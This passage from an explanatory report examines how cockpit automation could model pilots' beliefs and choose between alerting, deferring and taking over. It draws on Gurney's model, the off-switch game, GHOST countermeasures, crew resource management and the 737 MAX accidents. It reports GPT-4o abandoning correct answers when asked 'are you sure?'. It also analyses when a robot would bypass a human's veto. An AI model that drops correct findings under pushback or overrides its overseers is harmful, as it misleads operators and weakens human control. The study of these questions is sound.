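Alice can also use the method to detect that Bob has misunderstood her. She runs the same inference on what he has seen to work out what he must have concluded. This assumes that both use the same inference procedure and have the same background knowledge, and Jha and Rushby leave other cases for later work. The assumption fails when a pilot and a machine have different terrain data. Alice can model a partner who has seen too few demonstrations, but not one who starts with false beliefs about the world, which is the harder problem in disagreements over control.

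### When reasoning about the pilot is worth the cost

Each added level of reasoning about beliefs takes more computation and can make the answer worse. Gurney cites simulated negotiations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but hurt in simpler ones. He also cites simulations by John H. Miller in which simple state machines evolved to cooperate and fight without anything resembling theory of mind.

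A cockpit assistant could improve a crew's performance without its model of their beliefs contributing anything. The clearest warning of this comes from ASIST, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. The coaches had abilities resembling theory of mind, but they had little chance to use them because the teams could do the tasks very well with little social interaction. Gurney, who co-wrote one of the evaluations, reports that the coaches still made valuable contributions. Because the tasks hardly called for theory of mind, this result cannot show that it is useless.

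Gurney's own causal model is meant to determine when an agent in a conflict should reason about the other's mind. Its main quantities run from 0 to 1, apart from relative sophistication, which can exceed 1:

- **Information asymmetry (IA)** is how far the two sides' information differs.
- **Accessible tractability (AT)** is how far the agent can work out the best response by analysis alone. It falls as the conflict becomes more complex.
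- **Relative sophistication (RS)** is the agent's own reasoning ability divided by its estimate of the other side's. A value far from 1 means that the agent thinks the two are mismatched.

The agent starts reasoning about the other's mind if a weighted sum passes the engagement threshold, θ_E:

λ₁ IA + λ₂ (1 − AT) + λ₃ |RS − 1| > θ_E

Gurney does not specify the weights. The following example uses invented weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and an invented threshold of 0.5.

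| Situation | IA | AT | RS | Sum | Reason about the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last chance to clear the ridge, with one known recovery | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 | No |
| Earlier in the descent, with several possible responses | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Hard problem, but both sides have the same information | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.56 | Yes |

The first two results fit the case of Auto GCAS, but the third exposes a problem with the formula. Gurney calls information asymmetry (IA) a precondition for theory of mind, yet the formula adds its terms, so the agent can start reasoning even when there is no asymmetry. He acknowledges that multiplying by IA would express the idea better, and leaves the choice to future experiments.

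A separate step decides whether the agent should use the result. It accepts its conclusion about the other's mind if

λ₄ OS + λ₅ S − λ₆ C > θ_A

where OS is the strength of the observable signals, S is the agent's own sophistication, C is the complexity of the conflict and θ_A is the acceptance threshold. This would let a machine form a guess about the pilot from one ambiguous glance and then discard it. Complexity has opposite effects in the two steps, since it makes the agent more likely to start reasoning about the other side and less likely to trust the result. In a confusing emergency, the machine might often do the work and throw it away, unless the emergency also produced much stronger signals.

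Relative sophistication fits the cockpit less well because it suits opponents who try to outthink each other, which pilots and autopilots rarely do. Gurney also describes a value of 1 as accurate calibration, but the ratio equals 1 whenever the machine estimates that the pilot is as sophisticated as itself, even if that estimate is wrong. In the model, an agent first estimates the other side by projecting from itself. If a machine kept this first estimate, the ratio would give it no reason to re-examine it.

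The model scores the agent on how accurately it represents the other side and treats behaviour separately, because people often act against what they know. That suits an operator model, which can be right about a pilot's beliefs even if the pilot then does something unexpected. But the scoring model covers a single encounter between two agents and has no separate variable for the time remaining, which matters a great deal when an aircraft is near the ground.

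Gurney has not tested the model in simulation or with human operators, and he has not fixed the exact form of most of its equations. He plans to start with simulations that compare its accuracy and computing effort with those of other methods. For now, the model is a list of plausible considerations in mathematical form, and designers could not use it to set a threshold in an aircraft.

### Language models and false beliefs

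A language model could let a machine crew member talk with the pilot, and perhaps give it some theory of mind as well. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers on the subject (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), reports that language models matched adults on some standard tests, including false-belief tests, and in some studies outperformed people on sixth-order reasoning. They still made mistakes when familiar problems were changed slightly and on harder tests designed for them. Researchers have also found representations of other people's beliefs inside the models, and altering these changed the models' answers. This suggests that the models do more than repeat memorised stories, though not reliably.

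Anthia Solaki and Karel van den Bosch tested the reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a safety-critical setting by rewriting the false-belief test as six stories about a patrol. Some stayed close to the standard version, while others changed what a character could see or whose belief the question was about. In July 2024 they gave the model six prompts about each story, 20 times each, for 720 answers. They used half the prompts to ask about the facts or a character's belief, and the other half to ask the model to confirm the answer it had just given.

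GPT-4o did best on a story that changed only the characters, objects and places of the Sally and Anne test. When the researchers added another person, it often confused the two characters' beliefs and gave the answer that was right for the standard version. Its justifications were often inconsistent, even when its first answer was correct. When asked to confirm its answer, it often apologised and changed it.

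The reversals would be a serious fault in a cockpit, where crews confirm instructions before acting on them. If a machine correctly inferred that the pilot had missed the ridge, then withdrew the inference when asked "are you sure?", it could leave the pilot worse informed than before. The confusion between characters matters too, because two pilots in the same cockpit may have seen different displays.

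Solaki and van den Bosch call their study preliminary. It tested only GPT-4o and had no human comparison group. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so its failures don't show how the models of 2026 would perform. Gurney (2026) writes that leading models clearly reason about minds only when asked to, and tend to fail beyond the standard examples, but the studies he cites date from 2023 and 2024. Cockpit software could also easily prompt a model to reason about minds whenever a conflict began.

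Solaki and van den Bosch suggest using the language model for conversation and leaving the reasoning about beliefs to logical or Bayesian methods. Engineers could then inspect how the machine reached its conclusion about the pilot. The language model would still have to turn the pilot's words into evidence and the conclusion into a message, and a mistake in either step could make the message wrong even if the reasoning was correct.

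## Choosing whether to inform, yield or take over

A machine that estimates a 0.64 probability that the pilot is unaware still has to choose a response, and some mistakes are worse than others. An unnecessary alert distracts the pilot for a few seconds, an unnecessary takeover could injure passengers or put the aircraft in the path of other traffic, and a failure to act could kill everyone on board.

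### Six possible responses

The machine's options run roughly from the least intrusive to the most intrusive:

| Response | In the descent towards high ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Leave the controls alone and keep observing | Uses up the time left for a recovery |
| Inform | Sound a caution and show the ridge | The pilot may not take it in |
| Ask | "Do you intend to level off?" | A mistaken pilot may sincerely give the wrong answer |
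| Argue | "High ground in 40 seconds. Two position sources agree." | Takes time, and can persuade a pilot who was right |
| Limit | Block any steeper descent but leave the pilot the other controls | May block a manoeuvre the pilot needs |
| Take over | Climb | The pilot may have had a good reason to descend |

The order is approximate, because a loud alarm at a busy moment can disturb a crew more than a limit they never reach. The machine can also yield at any stage by accepting the pilot's answer or returning control. Regulators have begun to write requirements for machines that negotiate with their operators.

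### From a probability to a decision

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing a response. For each one, the designer estimates the loss, meaning how bad the outcome would be, if the pilot is aware of the ridge and if the pilot is unaware. The machine weights each loss by the probability of that case and adds the two to get the response's expected loss. It then chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

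The following costs are invented, like the probabilities in the terrain example:

| Response | Cost if the pilot is aware | Cost if the pilot is unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Alert | 1 | 20 |
| Take over | 30 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the pilot is unaware, the expected costs are

- wait: 100*p*
- alert: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 1 + 19*p*
- take over: 30 × (1 − *p*) = 30 − 30*p*

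The estimate of *p* was 0.10 before the caution, 0.40 after the pilot failed to react to it, and 0.64 after the pilot also failed to glance at the terrain display.

| Probability that the pilot is unaware | Wait | Alert | Take over | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.9 | 27 | Alert |
| 0.40 | 40 | 8.6 | 18 | Alert |
| 0.64 | 64 | 13.2 | 10.8 | Take over |

Alerting and taking over have the same expected loss when 1 + 19*p* = 30 − 30*p*, which gives *p* = 29/49, or about 0.59. Above that, the machine should take over. Waiting is best only when *p* is below 1/81, or about 0.01, because the loss from an alert is so small compared with the loss from a crash.

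The result depends on how well alerts work. If a crash costs 100, a cost of 20 for alerting an unaware pilot means that about one alert in five fails. But by the time *p* reaches 0.40, the pilot has already ignored a caution, so a second alert may well be less effective than the first. If it failed half the time, its cost would rise from 20 to 50 and the switching point would fall from 0.59 to 0.37, so the machine should take over at 0.40.

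When *p* is 0.40, the machine could also wait to see whether the pilot glances at the terrain display before deciding. With the likelihoods used earlier, the pilot has an even chance of glancing. If the pilot doesn't glance, *p* rises to 0.64 and the machine takes over, with an expected loss of 10.8. If the pilot does, *p* falls to 0.16 and the machine gives an alert, with an expected loss of about 4. The average is 7.4, compared with 8.6 for alerting immediately. The machine should therefore wait only if the delay itself adds less than about 1.2 units of expected loss.

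### What the costs leave out

Waiting becomes more dangerous as the aircraft nears the ridge, and the only climb that still clears it may be violent. Fixed penalties for each action don't capture this change, so a real system would have to recalculate them continually, as Auto GCAS recalculates its escape path.

The costs also apply to each alert separately, although frequent false alerts change how operators respond to later ones. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that, in a survey of 26 air traffic controllers who had experienced false warnings of conflicts between aircraft, 73 per cent reported a higher workload and 38 per cent reported reduced situation awareness. If these self-reports from a small sample are accurate, a false alert can make operators less aware of the things that alerts are meant to help them notice. A cost of 1 may therefore be much too low for a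 system that gives many false alerts.

An alert can also contradict a display the pilot trusts. *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information* (Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 108 pilots about such conflicts. The pilots acted on a source because they trusted it, because they had been trained or were required to use it, or because it indicated the greater danger. A pilot who acts on the source indicating the greater danger would follow a terrain warning over a display that shows a clear path. But a pilot who has seen the terrain system give false warnings may trust the display more.

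The table has no column for an incapacitated pilot, for whom an alert would cost as much as waiting, or for a pilot who correctly believes that there is no ridge. A machine with only two categories would probably classify the second pilot as unaware and assign a takeover zero cost, although it costs at least as much as taking over from an aware pilot. Suppose a quarter of the 0.64 probability assigned to "unaware" really belongs to pilots who are right. The probability that the pilot is unaware of a real ridge is then only 0.48. If the costs for a pilot who is right are the same as for an aware pilot, the expected cost is 10.1 for alerting and 15.6 for taking over, so the machine should alert.

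Someone also has to decide that a needless takeover is 30 per cent as bad as a crash, because that figure cannot be measured from the pilot's eyes or reactions. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar judgement when they ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions.

### The off-switch game

So far, the machine has used the pilot's behaviour only to estimate what the pilot knows. The pilot's reply to a proposed action can also be evidence of whether the action is a good idea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to show when a machine gains by letting a human overrule it.

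A robot is considering an action whose value to the human it does not know for certain. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. A rational human in this game knows the action's value and allows it only if that value is positive. If the robot waits for the human's decision, it therefore acts only when the action would help. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacked, much as the glance at the terrain display did.

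Suppose a climb is worth +10 if there is a ridge ahead and −10 if there isn't, because it would take the aircraft towards traffic above. The machine assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the ridge, so climbing at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the machine instead defers by proposing the climb to a pilot who knows whether there is a ridge and always answers correctly, the pilot will refuse when there is none, and the expected value rises by 3 to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

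If the pilot sometimes gives the wrong answer, the gain shrinks:

| How often the pilot answers wrongly | Value of deferring | Gain over climbing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7 | 3 |
| 10% of the time | 6 | 2 |
| 30% of the time | 4 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 2 | −2 |

In this example, the machine should defer to the pilot as long as the pilot is less likely to be wrong. If the machine is certain about the ridge, it will calculate that deferring to a perfect pilot gains nothing and that deferring to a fallible one makes the expected outcome worse. This is dangerous if its certainty comes from a faulty map.

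Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use noisy rationality instead of a fixed error rate, so costly mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. They write the probability that the human allows an action of value *U* as

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means a more error-prone human, the reverse of its earlier meaning. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

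Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty, σ², multiplied by how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random, where Pr(C) is the probability that the human goes against the robot's best guess. Deferring benefits the robot when it is very unsure and the human's decisions are informative, but not when it has good reason to be confident and the human is unreliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch.

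Making a machine very unsure of itself is a poor way to make it safe, because a machine that is less confident than its evidence justifies keeps asking about actions it should simply take. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game so that the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what the human values. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

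The game is an imperfect model of the cockpit. It was designed for a machine that has incomplete information about what the human wants, whereas a pilot and a terrain system usually share a goal and differ about the facts. The calculation still works if the pilot knows whether there is a ridge, but an unaware pilot's refusal to climb is poor evidence that climbing is wrong. The machine therefore has to estimate the pilot's beliefs to determine how much weight to give the pilot's veto. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of new information, whereas an aircraft can check other sensors before it asks the pilot.

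The human in the game always answers, but a pilot may not, so a designer has to choose whether the system treats silence as approval or refusal. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, built both options into a simulator for air traffic controllers. Under management by consent, the system carried out its advice only if the controller approved within 15 seconds. Under management by exception, it went ahead after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. A pilot who is unconscious needs management by exception, while one who is right but too busy to reply needs management by consent. The published analysis combined the two conditions, so it cannot show which one works better.

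### Removing the display that holds the pilot's attention

An alert helps only if the operator notices it, and operators absorbed in a conflict often don't. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron tested a cognitive countermeasure that briefly removes the information a pilot is fixated on and shows an explanation of the problem in its place.

Their software compared a flight with a model of its goals, its planned steps and its hard constraints. It treated a departure from the plan as a conflict only if the departure affected a hard constraint. For example, landing with an unusual flap setting was merely inconsistent with the plan, while trying to land without being able to see the runway was a conflict.

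The pilots flew a simulator from Toulouse-Blagnac airport to nearby Francazal, where fog or bad weather hid the runway. The safe choice was to return to Blagnac. When the software detected the conflict, an experimenter could blank for a few seconds the navigation instrument the pilot was watching, replace it with a short warning, and show an explanation and a solution on the central display.

| Outcome | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
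|---|---|---|
| Returned to Blagnac | 0 | 9 |
| Landed by luck through a gap in the fog | 3 | 1 |
| Crashed | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **12** |

The nine pilots who turned back credited the countermeasure. Two of the three who carried on said they had deliberately flown badly to test the simulator. The third noticed nothing and circled Francazal five times before the experimenter intervened.

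The difference between the groups is large, but the groups may not have been comparable. Every pilot in the countermeasure group had circled at least twice before the intervention, while five of the seven others crashed or landed after a single circuit. Pilots who circle for longer may be more cautious and more willing to turn back. In addition, a human triggered the countermeasures, so the experiment could not show whether software would choose the right moment.

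The wording mattered too. Pilots ignored the first message, "Don't land", because they thought it was a bug in the simulator, but they responded at once to "Fly back to Blagnac". The experimenter also made displays blink to point out simpler errors, such as landing gear left down, and all nine pilots concerned corrected them immediately.

*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* reports a later experiment with a ground robot, which had random assignment and a control group of similar size to the treatment group. Twenty-three French defence staff steered the robot by video to read a sign. At the critical moment, its battery ran low and it began to drive itself back to base. All the participants had learned beforehand to let it return. In the control group, only small changes on the screen indicated the low battery. For the others, the video disappeared for one second, an explanation replaced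 it for three, and the video then returned with the explanation over it for another three.

Eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the sign, and all eight said they had not noticed the low battery. In the countermeasure group, only one of 11 kept trying. After the failure, the control group looked at the video 91 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the countermeasure group. The control group's heart rates also rose more.

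This is good evidence that the countermeasure as a whole worked, but it doesn't show that removing the video was necessary, because the countermeasure group also saw a clear explanation where they were already looking. The same message might have worked as well without blanking the video for a second. The one participant who persisted had understood the message but thought the battery would last, so the remaining disagreement was about judgement rather than missing information.

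Blanking a display can be dangerous, so *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* recommends it only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a gentler method on 22 air traffic controllers. They tinted the whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds, faintly enough to leave it readable, and did not tell the controllers what the flash meant. It shortened reaction times and improved detection, and the half of the participants who guessed its purpose detected 91.7 per cent of the notifications. Explaining the flash in training might help controllers who don't guess its purpose.

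A more effective alert would change the decision about the ridge. Suppose a countermeasure has a loss of 3 if the pilot is aware, because it interrupts them, and only 10 if the pilot is unaware, because it fails half as often as an ordinary alert. If the probability that the pilot is unaware is 0.64, the countermeasure's expected loss is 7.5, compared with 10.8 for taking over. The machine should then use the countermeasure first, provided there is still time to take over if it fails.

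### Advice in the controller's own style

People may also reject sound advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Westin studied this with air traffic controllers. He calls the match between a machine's way of solving problems and the operator's "strategic conformance".

Sixteen air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator without advice. Weeks later they saw the same traffic again, rotated and with the waypoints renamed so that they would not recognise it. This time the simulator offered solutions that supposedly came from automation. Half were recordings of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but safe solutions. For example, a controller might have turned one aircraft right, while the colleague had slowed the other.

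| Measure | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The method isolates style unusually well because no program had to imitate a controller. None of the participants reported recognising their own solutions, and they rejected a quarter of them. Westin suggests that they may have learned from the earlier session or may not solve the same problem consistently. In a later analysis, he found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind another, but not about details such as whether to turn left or right. A machine that copied a controller's exact headings would therefore be copying choices that vary from day to day.

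Conformance could reduce disagreements over method. If a pilot prefers to turn away from high ground and both a turn and a climb would be safe, the machine could suggest the turn. Conformance helps less with disagreements over facts, since a pilot who sees no ridge has no reason to turn or climb. It could also make operators more likely to accept bad advice. The main experiment used only safe solutions, so it could not test whether controllers would notice a mistake in advice that resembled their own work. Westin warns that such systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

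### Sharing the steering wheel

Designers of driver assistance distinguish between trading control, in which the driver and the automation take turns, and sharing it, in which both steer at once. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the automation's target angle while the driver holds it. The driver feels the motor's force, and the automation measures the driver's force with a sensor.

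In a simple version, the motor behaves like a spring:

motor torque = K × (automation's preferred angle − actual angle)

K is the stiffness of the spring. If the driver's arms also behave like a spring, with stiffness D, the wheel settles at the weighted average of the two preferred angles:

wheel angle = (K × automation's angle + D × driver's angle) / (K + D)

Suppose the automation's target is to turn the wheel 10 degrees to the right, the driver wants to go straight on, and K is 0.1 newton-metres per degree. These figures are invented.

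| Driver's grip | D | Wheel angle |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.05 | 6.7° right |
| Normal | 0.3 | 2.5° right |
| Firm | 0.9 | 1.0° right |

Authority therefore varies continuously. Drivers can relax when they agree and hold the wheel more firmly when they disagree, without having to press a button or remember which mode is active. They also feel a disagreement as soon as it begins, whereas the Interflug captain had no such cue that the tailplane was moving against him.

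Averaging works badly when the two plans are incompatible. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right with equal force, the car goes straight into it. One of them has to give way, but the force on the wheel conveys only the direction the other is steering, not the reason. A driver who feels a pull to the right cannot tell whether the automation has detected a cyclist or misread a road marking.

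The designer also has to choose K. A weak spring cannot correct a driver who steers firmly in the wrong direction, but a strong one can overpower a driver who is right. The automation could adjust K to its estimate of the driver's awareness, but the driver would then feel different forces in the same situation on different days, which might make the wheel harder to understand. A relaxed grip is also ambiguous, because a driver who agrees with the automation and one who has fallen asleep both let it steer.

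### Challenge and response

Airlines had to solve a similar problem between people. In the 1970s, investigators found that many crashes involved mechanically sound aircraft whose crews had failed to work together. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the available people, equipment and information. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, propose extending this approach to machines.

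One of its routines is "verbalise, verify, monitor". Before acting, a pilot states the intention, for example "I intend to turn right". The other pilot checks it against the crew's plan and confirms or questions it. Both then check that the aircraft does what they expect. If the routine were used in the descent towards high ground, the pilot would say "descending to 3,000 feet" and the machine would answer "the ridge on this path is at 3,400". This would reveal the disagreement before the aircraft was near the ridge, and the machine would not have to infer the pilot's intention from the controls.

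Several other principles could guide a machine's behaviour:

- A message counts as communicated only when the receiver has acknowledged it. Until then, the sender tries other words or another channel, so a machine whose alarm goes unanswered might change to speech or a message on the display the pilot is watching.
- Crew members expect errors from everyone, including themselves, and point them out without blame.
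- They monitor each other's workload and mental state, and take over tasks when a colleague is overloaded.
- One person remains in charge.

These principles describe behaviour that engineers can observe and test. Crew training moved in the same direction. Early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots disliked this, and it did not reliably change what they did in the cockpit. Airlines later concentrated on specific behaviours and had crews practise them in simulators.

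Crew resource management teaches a junior pilot how to challenge a captain. It leaves the captain in charge, but that does not settle what to do when the captain rejects the challenge. Airlines commonly teach that after two unanswered challenges, the other pilot should assume the captain is incapacitated and take control. A machine could follow the same rule, and this would help if the pilot were unconscious. But a pilot absorbed in another problem may also fail to answer, and the takeover would then be unexpected. The rule also does not apply to a pilot who answers and is wrong.

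Human crews also bring shared training and experience to these routines. A first officer who says "check altitude" can usually tell from the captain's reply whether the captain has understood. A machine that recognises only the word "checked" could treat the exchange as complete while the captain is still looking at the wrong altimeter.

### Tool or teammate

How the pilot reacts to a challenge from an automated system may depend on what the pilot thinks the system is. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that people have two kinds of mental model of an AI system, and that disagreements unfold differently under each.

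A pilot who sees the machine as a tool treats a disagreement with it as a technical matter. A terrain warning, for example, may come from an old database or a poor position fix, so the pilot wants to know what data the machine used and how reliable they are. The pilot's trust depends on the machine's past performance, and evidence can settle the disagreement.

A pilot who sees the machine as a teammate may also read roles and motives into the disagreement. A warning repeated three times can then seem like a lack of confidence in the pilot, and a takeover can seem like insubordination. The pilot's trust depends partly on whether the machine seems to be on the same side. More terrain data may not help if the pilot objects to being interrupted during a difficult approach. The machine might do better to acknowledge the pilot's plan before warning about the terrain: "You're descending for the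 approach. The ridge is before the runway."

This distinction affects how a machine should argue. Matthews and his co-authors suggest matching the machine's dialogue to the human's mental model. The machine would then need to estimate how the pilot sees it, as well as what the pilot believes about the ridge. A friendly manner also carries a risk, because a pilot may expect a machine that sounds like a colleague to understand the situation as a colleague would.

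Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, since few people have yet had humanlike disagreements with machines. Much of their evidence comes from conflicts between people, and the machine studies they cite mostly measure attitudes. In one of his smaller experiments, Westin gave five controllers advice that supposedly came from either a human or automation. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but the source made no clear difference to their decisions in the simulator. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A controller who receives one line of advice also has little chance to see its source as a teammate.

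## When the model of the operator is wrong

A machine can apply a decision rule correctly and still choose badly if its model of the operator is wrong. The error can also be in the designers' analysis rather than the software. The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX did not model the pilot, but Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to a fault in a particular way. Two crews responded differently, and 346 people died when their aircraft crashed.

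### The pilots Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the system after the accidents. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes how the original version worked:

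- It operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.
- It moved the tailplane when the angle of attack passed a threshold, and a high reading from one sensor was enough.
- The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
- If they did so and the reading stayed high, it moved the tailplane again after five seconds.

If a sensor was stuck at a high reading, this cycle could therefore repeat for as long as the pilots kept correcting it.

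Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and carry out the emergency procedure they had memorised. The guidance the NTSB quotes says "immediate" without specifying a number of seconds. On these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

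Boeing also had pilots respond to the failure in a simulator, but it simulated the failure by moving the tailplane directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. They did not get the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the flight from the pilots' side in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and kept shaking. Seconds later, alerts showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit were giving different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain asked the first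 officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and later had trouble finding the checklist.

MCAS had not yet acted because the flaps were still extended. The crew did not know the system existed, and they armed it when they retracted the flaps.

Pulling back on the column normally triggers a switch that stops the tailplane's electric motor if the autopilot or another automatic function is pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. As on the Interflug A310, a column movement that usually overrode the automation did not do so in one mode. A pilot who did not know which function was moving the tailplane could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

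MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain countered it each time with the switches on his control wheel. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

After the crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to switch off the tailplane's motor and leave it off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had therefore probably heard of MCAS when the same failure occurred on 10 March 2019. The captain began to correct the tailplane's first movement about 12 seconds after it started. The crew then appear to have switched off the motor, as instructed, but the tailplane was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling back to hold level flight. About half a minute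 before impact, the motor was apparently on again. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then the makers of all other US-certified airliners, to review every assessment that relied on an immediate and correct response from pilots, and to consider all the alarms a fault could cause. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It also asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which of several alarms to deal with first, and then require airliners to have them. The NTSB's chairman said the report addressed the gap between the assumptions and what crews had experienced, and did not judge the pilots' actions.

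The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that had already found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a given design.

Much of the known follow-up is research and guidance. FAA (2021) announced a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts, and FAA (2022) promised to evaluate its rules and industry standards for human-machine interfaces. The Volpe Center, a government research centre, analysed operational data for the FAA on how crews respond. In a separate review for the agency, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz still listed manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates among the research gaps. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) listed twelve topics for improvement, including assumptions about flight crews, response time and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA (2024) then set out a method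 for predicting crew errors, in which designers first define their assumptions.

Congress went further and set a condition on design approvals in law. Once the FAA has issued certain new regulations, it may not approve a new or amended design covered by that law unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, supported by test data or other technical validation.

### Five ways to be wrong about a pilot

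Software that models its operator can repeat the mistakes in Boeing's assessment, such as attributing the wrong belief to the operator. Boeing expected a crew to conclude that the tailplane was moving by itself, but the first alarms on the Lion Air flight suggested a stall or a faulty airspeed reading, and the captain called for the airspeed procedure. Software that made this mistake would explain the wrong problem to the crew.

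Designers can also project their own knowledge onto the operator. Barshi and colleagues point out that the tailplane's behaviour was completely predictable to someone who knew the design, but looked random to the pilot. An agent in Gurney's model starts with a similar projection, and a pilot who sits still and says little gives the agent few signals for correcting it.

Assuming too much rationality is a related error. Boeing assumed that pilots would remember their procedures and act at once, whereas Barshi and colleagues interpret the first officer's lapses as likely symptoms of stress. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person who plans only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because they do not see the larger one further off. A program that assumes longer planning concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant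 one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality damaged the program's inferences far more than irrational behaviour that the program modelled correctly. A pilot thinking only about the next ten seconds might continue a descent for the same reason, and a program that assumed more foresight would take this as strong evidence that the pilot did not know about the ridge.

Even an accurate model of the average pilot can be wrong about the one flying. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They noticed the tailplane moving, switched off its motor and reached their destination. On the accident flight, the captain kept the aircraft under control, but the first officer could not.

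The handover between them also shows how an estimate can become outdated. A monitor that had recorded the captain making more than 20 successful corrections could reasonably have inferred that the pilot flying was coping. After he gave up the controls, those observations no longer applied to the pilot flying.

### The terrain example with one wrong number

In the terrain example, the machine estimated a 0.64 probability that the pilot was unaware of the ridge, so it took over. It assumed that only 10 per cent of aware pilots would fail to react to the caution within five seconds. Suppose the true figure is 30 per cent, because many of them are already planning to level off or are busy with the radio. Everything else stays the same.

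| | Machine's calculation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Aware pilots who do not react | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of unawareness after no reaction | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Probability of unawareness after no glance | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Expected cost of alerting | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| Expected cost of taking over | 10.8 | 18.8 |

The machine takes over at an expected cost of about 18.8, when an alert would have had an expected cost of about 8.1. Taking over is the right choice by the machine's own figures, so it can't detect the mistake from its calculation.

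A much smaller error would also have changed the right response. Taking over is best only if fewer than about 12.3 per cent of aware pilots fail to react, and the machine's figure of 10 per cent is close to that limit. Just above the limit, however, the two responses are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. The loss from the wrong choice grows by about half a unit for every 0.01 by which the true probability of unawareness falls below the switching point of 0.59.

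A simulator trial could easily miss an error of this size. If two of 20 aware pilots failed to react, the designer would estimate a failure rate of 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 32 per cent.

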